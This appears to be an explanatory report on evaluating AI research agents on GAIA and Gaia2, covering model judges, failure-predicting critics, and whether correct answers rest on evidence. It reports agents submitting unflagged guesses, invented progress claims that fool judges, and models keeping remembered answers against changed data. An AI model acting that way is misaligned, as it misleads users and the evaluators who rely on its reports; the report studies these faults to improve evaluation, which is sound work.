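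A judge tends to correlate more strongly with the average of three experts' scores than with one expert's scores, because averaging reduces individual error. If the experts' scores correlated at 0.7 with one another, a judge that correlated at 0.80 with each expert would correlate at about 0.89 with their average. ClawTrack's experts agreed more closely than in this example, so averaging probably added only about 0.04 to the judge's correlation.

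The scoring categories are also unclear. The experts scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, but in the published run the judge also gave scores such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Kappa, unlike the correlation, needs fixed categories, and the account of the test doesn't explain how the researchers assigned these scores, or the experts' averages, to them.

ClawTrack is good evidence that a model can apply a concrete rubric to a single step almost as people do, but weaker evidence that it can recognise sound reasoning in a long GAIA trace without a rubric for that question. Rubrics could be written for all 165 validation questions, since the annotators' steps are public. The grading would take relatively little computation, as ClawTrack's judge used only about 21% as many input tokens as the agents it graded.

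### Fluent reasoning can mislead a judge

People and model judges may agree on ordinary traces and still differ on misleading ones. An agent's trace contains its actions, their results and the agent's description of what it is doing. A judge that relies on that description may miss places where the results contradict it.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested model judges on 800 runs of web tasks, rewriting the agents' reasoning but leaving their actions and observations unchanged. The rewritten reasoning made judges much more likely to accept failed runs. Invented signs of progress misled them more than changes in style did. Warnings in the prompt and extra computation for the judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

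On the clinical-trial question, an agent might write "I have confirmed that the trial ran from January to May 2018" when the page it opened showed no dates. A judge that accepts this claim will rate the reasoning as sound, but requiring the judge to quote the tool result containing the dates would make it more likely to detect that the claim is unsupported.

Judges also have trouble noticing missing steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed steps from written chains of reasoning and found that judges consistently overestimated how complete the remaining reasoning was. These chains weren't agent traces, but omitted checks are also a common fault in GAIA runs, and nothing in the text draws attention to a search that the manager never requested.

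Judges can also favour longer traces, even when the extra steps add nothing. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes this bias, as well as judges' failure to notice calls to tools that don't exist or wrong values passed to real ones. The researchers test for such weaknesses by damaging a good trace in one of nine ways and checking whether the judge prefers the original.

A similar test would suit GAIA because it needs few new expert labels. An evaluator could take a trace that experts had found sound, delete a date check or change a number in the search agent's report, and see whether the judge's score falls. Unlike an average agreement score, the results would show which faults the judge can detect.

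### Predicting failure and preventing it

A judge that agrees with people may still be poor at predicting whether the final answer will be right. In ClawTrack, process scores correlated with success at 0.466, accounting for about 22% of the variation in outcomes. That is reasonable for a process measure, which would be redundant if it correlated perfectly with success. ProtocolBench's quality scores would probably track success more closely, but only because the judge has the correct answer and the rubric uses it.

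Researchers have to act on a judge's scores and measure what changes to find out whether the judge is useful. Wu and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 successful runs with high process scores, and trained the same models on 5,000 successful runs chosen at random. Selecting runs by process score raised the average task score, which a separate grader assigns, from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest model and by similar amounts for the other two. Among successful runs, those with high process scores were therefore more useful for training.

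Correcting an agent during a run is harder. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure from agents' steps on GAIA and HotPotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts. On tasks it hadn't seen, its AUROC was 0.936, meaning that it would rate a random step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time.

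The critic was trained on final outcomes, not on human judgments of reasoning. Every step of a failed run counted as an example of failure, even if the step itself was sensible. The critic could therefore score well partly by recognising difficult questions, without locating any mistake.

When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both methods with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. They ran each version three times on 30 GAIA tasks.

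| Agent's model | Success without intervention | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |

All 12 results were worse than leaving the agent alone. With so few tasks, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points, so the losses for Qwen and GLM are uncertain, but those for MiniMax are far too large to dismiss.

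An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. If p is the normal failure rate, r the share of failures it rescues and d the share of successes it ruins, then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 questions. An intervention that rescues 20% of the failures (r) gains 12 answers, but if it also ruins 35% of the successes (d), it loses 14. The intervention improves accuracy only when the agent's failure rate (p) is greater than d / (r + d), which is 64% here. For MiniMax on GAIA, even the best version of the intervention must have ruined at least 64% of the runs that would have succeeded.

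The formula is an accounting identity, so it always fits the runs used to calculate r and d. Vasudev and colleagues used it more usefully, to predict the result of a larger test. They estimated both rates in a pilot of 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Qwen failed about 89% of these tasks, above the estimated threshold of 82%, so the pilot predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

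On HotPotQA, the critic did harm by interrupting agents in their first two steps, when they already had the right answer. In one run, the agent immediately identified the actress from the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic's warning prompted a search, the search triggered another warning, and the agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer.

The researchers estimated that even a critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would raise success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish two runs and always choosing the better one would raise it by 7 to 11 points, but that would require a judge that could recognise the right answer. In a small test, the critic chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases with one model and 2 of 8 with another.

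In its standard warning, the critic told the agent only that the action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. A person who stepped in could explain what was wrong, which may be why human corrections helped so much in Atla's experiment. More detailed advice from a model had mixed effects on HotPotQA. With the warning method, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0% when it received this advice, still below its 57.0% without intervention, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

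## Correct answers without supporting evidence

An agent can submit the right answer without finding good evidence for it, or research a question well and still be marked wrong. The table shows the four possible cases, using the clinical-trial question whose answer is 90 as an example.

| | Evidence supports the answer | Evidence doesn't support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked correct** | **Correct and grounded:** the agent opens the right trial, checks its dates and reads 90 | **Correct but unsupported:** the agent never opens the trial and submits 90 anyway |
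| **Marked wrong** | **Wrong after sound work:** the agent reads 90 on the right page and submits "90 participants" | **Wrong after unsound work:** the agent invents an enrollment of 120 |

Final-answer accuracy merges the two cases in each row. It gives full marks to both correct answers and zero to both wrong ones.

An agent can give a correct answer without supporting evidence by guessing. A guess is unlikely to produce "White; 5876", but it can succeed when a question has only a few plausible answers. An agent may also remember a fact from training, as the manager tried to do with the Girls Who Code statistic, or remember a leaked answer. The Claude Code solver that gave the right number of Florida crocodiles without a recorded search may have remembered either.

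Two mistakes can also cancel out. In the ice-cream question, an agent might read the butterfat content as one percentage point too high and compare it with a federal standard that is also one percentage point too high. The difference would still be +4.6.

### An agent that can't declare its own work finished

In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to stop agents from submitting unsupported answers. They compared it with the ordinary ReAct loop, in which the model doing the task also decides when the task is complete, so it can stop as soon as it has a plausible guess.

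DeReAct divides this loop among three models:

- **The Brain** does the task. It gets the same instructions as the ReAct agent and proposes one action at a time.
- **The Critic** checks each action before it runs. On GAIA, it looks for syntax errors and clear conflicts with the question, such as a result in Fahrenheit when the question asks for Celsius.
- **The Context Manager** reads the result of each action and rewrites a list of the facts found so far, leaving out any reasoning by the Brain that the results don't support. The run ends successfully only when this model decides that the evidence is sufficient.

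The Context Manager labels each finding as confirmed, calculated, approximate or indirect. If a question asks for the exact heading in a document, a search result that quotes the heading counts as indirect, so the agent has to open the document. This example closely resembles the validation question whose key is "THE CASTLE", so the researchers may have written the instructions with some of the test questions in mind.

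Both designs were run three times on each of the 165 validation questions, with three different models as the Brain, and their answers were marked by quasi-exact match.

| Brain | ReAct, pass@1 | DeReAct, pass@1 | ReAct, pass@3 | DeReAct, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | 47.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% | 73.3% |

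Only Qwen3's gain in pass@1 was statistically significant. With Opus, the two designs performed about equally well, although the Context Manager rejected 56% of the Brain's proposed final answers. The completion check accounts for most of the effect on GAIA. DeReAct without the Critic did as well as the full system with Opus, and the Critic alone lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

The level result for Opus also depends on how the researchers set up the check. They tried two models as Context Manager and two limits on how much recent history the Brain could see. Across the four combinations, accuracy differed from ReAct's by −5.0, −3.0, +0.2 and +1.0 points. The main results use the +1.0 combination, which cost an average of $4.85 per run, against $1.70 for ReAct.

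### What a judge found in the traces

To find out whether the answers rested on evidence, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 read each complete trace without the answer key. The judge answered three yes-or-no questions:

1. **Is the evidence complete?** The final answer must follow from information in the trace. A single unsupported claim in the answer is enough for a "no".
2. **Did the agent respect the source requirements?** If the question names a source, the agent must have used it.
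3. **Did the agent admit to guessing?** This includes openly stating that it was uncertain or had made an assumption.

The table gives the share of traces for which the judge answered "yes". The first three columns are for ReAct.

| | Qwen3, ReAct | Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | Opus 4.5, ReAct | Opus 4.5, DeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All answers** | | | | |
| Evidence complete | 36.7% | 55.7% | 61.3% | 69.7% |
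| Source requirements met | 57.3% | 77.7% | 82.7% | 89.1% |
| Admitted guessing | 37.6% | 23.1% | 21.0% | 15.1% |
| **Correct answers** | | | | |
| Complete evidence and required sources | 69.4% | 71.9% | 78.4% | 82.6% |
| Admitted guessing | 10.0% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| **Wrong answers** | | | | |
| Complete evidence and required sources | 17.5% | 33.5% | 29.3% | 44.0% |
| Admitted guessing | 52.2% | 40.1% | 47.0% | 32.0% |

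With Opus, DeReAct raised the share of traces with complete evidence by 8.4 points, while accuracy barely changed. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores would conclude that the extra check had almost no effect.

These percentages also make it possible to estimate how often each of the four cases occurred, if complete evidence stands for sound work.

| Opus 4.5 | ReAct | DeReAct |
|---|---|---|
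| Correct, evidence complete | 50% | 54% |
| Correct, evidence incomplete | 13% | 10% |
| Wrong, evidence complete | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong, evidence incomplete | 26% | 20% |

About one in five of ReAct's correct answers with Opus therefore lacked complete evidence. In most of those runs, the agent didn't flag its answer as a guess, so a user would have had no warning.

DeReAct had its largest effect on wrong answers, many of which now had supporting evidence. This helps developers, who can look for a misread question or a bad source instead of trying to explain a guess. It may help users less, because a wrong answer is more convincing when it has a proper source.

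All these figures depend on one model judge, and Vohra and colleagues do not report comparing its verdicts with those of human readers. The judge's definition of complete evidence is also close to the rule that the Context Manager enforces, so DeReAct was likely to do well on this measure if the Context Manager worked at all. However, the same judge model rated the Context Manager's decisions on final answers as poor in 16% of a sample of 100 GAIA runs.

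### Successes where DeReAct failed

One result in the paper suggests a much higher rate of unsupported answers, but it covers only runs in which DeReAct's Context Manager rejected at least one final answer. The researchers paired each of these runs with the ReAct run that had the same question and attempt number.

With Opus, about 148 of the 495 pairs met this condition, and DeReAct failed in about 90 of them. ReAct solved 15.6% of those 90, or about 14. The judge found complete evidence in only 20% of these 14 successes, or about three.

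The finding that 80% of correct answers were unsupported applies only to this small group. Among all of ReAct's correct answers with Opus, the judge found complete evidence in 80%. The small group differs because the researchers included only pairs in which the Context Manager had rejected an answer for lack of evidence and DeReAct's attempt had failed, although DeReAct may have solved the same question in another attempt. Good evidence was probably hard to find for these questions, so an agent that answered them correctly was more likely to have guessed.

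The 20% figure, which comes from the main version of the system, is also unstable. Vohra and colleagues report the same calculation for seven other versions with Opus, and the share of ReAct's successes with complete evidence ranges from 33% to 67%. The 20% figure is good evidence that some of ReAct's extra successes were lucky, but it can't show how common such luck is on GAIA.

### Orderly searches that fail and untidy ones that succeed

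*SearchAtlas* (2026), a study of search agents on three other web-research benchmarks, found that good searching sometimes led to wrong answers and poor searching sometimes led to correct ones. Sang, Li and colleagues automatically converted 1,350 traces from five agents into graphs. Each search is a point, and an arrow joins it to any later search or final answer that used its results. Another point represents the model's prior knowledge, so the graph also shows where a fact entered without a source. On 100 traces that people had also turned into graphs, the automatic arrows matched the human ones with an average F1 of 0.86.

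Sang and colleagues scored each graph on three properties:

- **Shape:** whether the evidence is organised in a way that suits the question. If each clue depends on the one before, most of the useful evidence should form a single chain. If the clues are independent, most of it should lead straight to the answer.
- **Use of the question's requirements:** whether searches that address the requirements contribute to the answer.
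- **Prior knowledge:** whether unsupported facts enter the searches behind the answer, or the answer itself.

The second property depends on where in the run a requirement appears. On BrowseComp, counting requirements that appeared in any search was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.46. Counting only those on the main path to the answer raised the AUROC to 0.76. In the clinical-trial question, an agent could search for "January–May 2018", discard the results and take its number from a different trial, yet still get credit on a checklist that records only whether it searched for the dates.

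The combined score predicted correctness fairly well, but with many exceptions. On BrowseComp, 56% of the runs in the top third by score had the right answer, compared with 8% in the bottom third, so almost half of the best-organised searches ended in a wrong answer.

The researchers examined 100 strong disagreements, of which 68 were high-scoring runs with wrong answers and 32 were low-scoring runs with right ones. In one high-scoring run, an agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It then gathered more material about them in an orderly way, despite retrieving facts that contradicted the question. In one low-scoring run, an agent reached the right answer through a series of nearly identical searches that gave it only scattered support. A smaller group of low-scoring runs succeeded by relying on prior knowledge.

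These disagreements don't match the four cases exactly. The Bruno Mars run was orderly but unsound, because the agent ignored contrary evidence. An agent that searches too much may still have good support for its answer. The graph shows how information moved through a run, but someone still has to check whether that information justified the answer.

### Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

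A trace can contain all the necessary evidence even if the agent would have given the same answer without it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this by changing the evidence and rerunning the agent. Their task was very different from GAIA. Agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology by analysing data files without web access.

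One question asks which gene researchers had used to identify a type of blood-vessel cell in human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li gave the agents the original data and three edited versions:

- **Harmless edit:** the rows and columns are in a different order, so the answer should stay the same.
- **Withdrawal:** PECAM1 is missing, so the data can no longer settle the question.
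- **Reversal:** the values for PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, have changed places, so the data now support PAX7.

After the withdrawal, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was not in the data but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the answer full marks.

The study's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, is the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or reports the missing support after the withdrawal, and chooses the newly supported answer after the reversal.

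Three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy on the original data but only 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. With no data, they still got 83% right. Accuracy and evidence-grounded accuracy ranked the models differently. Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly but had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31%, while Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 87% and an evidence-grounded accuracy of 56%.

Prior knowledge explains much of the drop. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, accuracy with the data hardly changed, but the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The models could analyse the data, but they often answered from prior knowledge instead when the gene was familiar. Random variation doesn't explain the drop, because answers stayed the same 98% of the time after a harmless edit.

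The 41% doesn't mean that the agents ignored the data in all the other runs. They could eliminate the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and a biologist might also suspect a labelling error if a well-known gene appeared in the wrong cells. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 18 questions. It can't serve as an estimate for GAIA, where most questions don't list options and the agent has to find its own sources.

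The method is still useful for GAIA because it tests reliance more directly than reading a trace does. Suppose two agents with identical traces open the trial's page, see 90 and submit 90. One would have submitted 84 if the page had shown 84, while the other already remembered 90 and would have submitted it regardless. A judge that sees only the original traces must give both agents the same score. Changing the page and running both agents again would distinguish them.

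To run this test on GAIA, an evaluator would have to control what the agent's web tools return, either by changing every source the agent could reach or by giving it a closed collection of saved pages. If only one page were changed, the agent might find the real enrollment in a journal article and rightly distrust the altered page. The evaluator would also have to change the answer key, since the official scorer would otherwise reject the answer that followed the new evidence.

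### When a correct answer is enough

One reasonable objection to requiring evidence is that a user who asks for an enrollment count wants the number, not proof that the agent opened a particular page. Some shortcuts are also valid. An agent that knows Paris is the capital of France doesn't need to look it up, and doing so would take extra time and money. The strict judge in the *DeReAct* study could count such an answer as unsupported if the fact appeared nowhere in the trace.

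The objection is strongest when the user can easily check the answer or the fact is stable and widely known. It is weaker for many GAIA questions, which are about what a particular source contained at a particular time. A remembered enrollment count may be out of date or belong to a different trial. If the user asks for the figure on the NIH website, an agent that never consulted the site hasn't done what the user asked, even if its number is right.

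The importance of supporting evidence also depends on whether a score is meant to predict how a system will do on new questions. A lucky guess on one question gives a user little reason to trust the next answer. Answering from memory is more reliable, but only for facts that were in the training data and haven't changed since.

Zhang and Li's measure allows for valid shortcuts better than a rule that every fact needs a source. It penalises agents only when they keep the old answer after the evidence has changed, not for having prior knowledge or for using a particular method.

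### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

The simplest remedy is a **joint score**, which counts a run only if its answer is both correct and grounded:

joint score = accuracy × share of correct answers that are grounded

For Opus 4.5, the joint score is the first row of the four-case estimates, about 50% for ReAct and 54% for DeReAct. This gap is wider than the one in accuracy, but it could still be due to chance. Sonnet's 4.2-point gain in accuracy in the same study wasn't statistically significant.

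A joint score should appear beside ordinary accuracy because it merges the other three cases into one. An agent that found the trial and submitted "90 participants" would score zero, just like one that invented a number. Joint scoring also requires the model judge that GAIA's designers wanted to avoid, unless people read the traces.

Checking **required sources** takes less judgement. Entrants could submit the address of the page they used and the passage that supports the answer, and a program could check the tool log to see whether the agent opened that page. This would suit questions that name their source, such as the NIH website. It would work less well for questions with many valid sources, or for calculated answers like +4.6 that may not appear on any page. An agent could also open the right page without using it.

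Evaluators can also let agents decline to answer. Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient. Agents never chose it when the data were intact, but chose it in 57% of runs after a withdrawal. With the option, the share of credit the benchmark still gave for the original answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped much less after a reversal, when the data did support an answer. GAIA has no such option and does not penalize wrong guesses, so always guessing is the best strategy for a high score.

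*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), Meta's successor to GAIA, checks the agent's actions. It replaces the live web with a simulated phone that has 101 tools and 12 apps, including email, a calendar and shopping. People wrote 800 of its 1,120 scenarios, and the other 320 are variants with added faults or with other agents in charge of the apps.

One Gaia2 task is to add a year to the age of every contact who is 24 or younger. A final message of "done" wouldn't show whether the agent had edited the right contacts, so Gaia2's verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of the necessary actions. It checks the details and timing of each action, the order of actions that depend on one another, and whether any necessary action is missing. The agent can read any amount without penalty, so Gaia2, like GAIA, doesn't prescribe how the agent finds information.

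The verifier matched the human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a model judge working alone. When the verifier passed a run, it was right 99% of the time, compared with 53% for the judge. The verifier also uses a language model, but only for flexible details such as the wording of a message.

The best system in the paper, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, passed 42.1% of the scenarios. Its scores varied widely between categories:

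| Category | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|
| Finding information | 79.6% |
| Carrying out a series of actions | 69.2% |
| Noticing ambiguous or impossible requests | 51.9% |
| Adapting to new events | 40.4% |
| Coping with faults and distractions | 35.4% |
| Working through other agents | 17.9% |
| Meeting deadlines | 0.0% |

The score of zero for deadlines is mostly due to slowness, because the simulated clock keeps running while the model thinks. When the researchers stopped counting that time, the score rose to 34.4%. All these results come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

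Researchers now use Gaia2 alongside GAIA. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports results on all 165 GAIA validation questions and on 128 scenarios from Gaia2's smaller subset. Froger and colleagues say that subset has 160 scenarios, so readers again have to check which scenarios a score covers. Meta asks entrants to its *Gaia2 Leaderboard* to run all seven categories.

Gaia2 only partly solves the problem of unsupported answers. Its contacts, messages and calendars are synthetic, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. But in one search task, the agent has to find the city where most of the user's friends live, and the verifier doesn't require it to have read every contact. An agent that looked at three contacts and guessed the right city could still pass.
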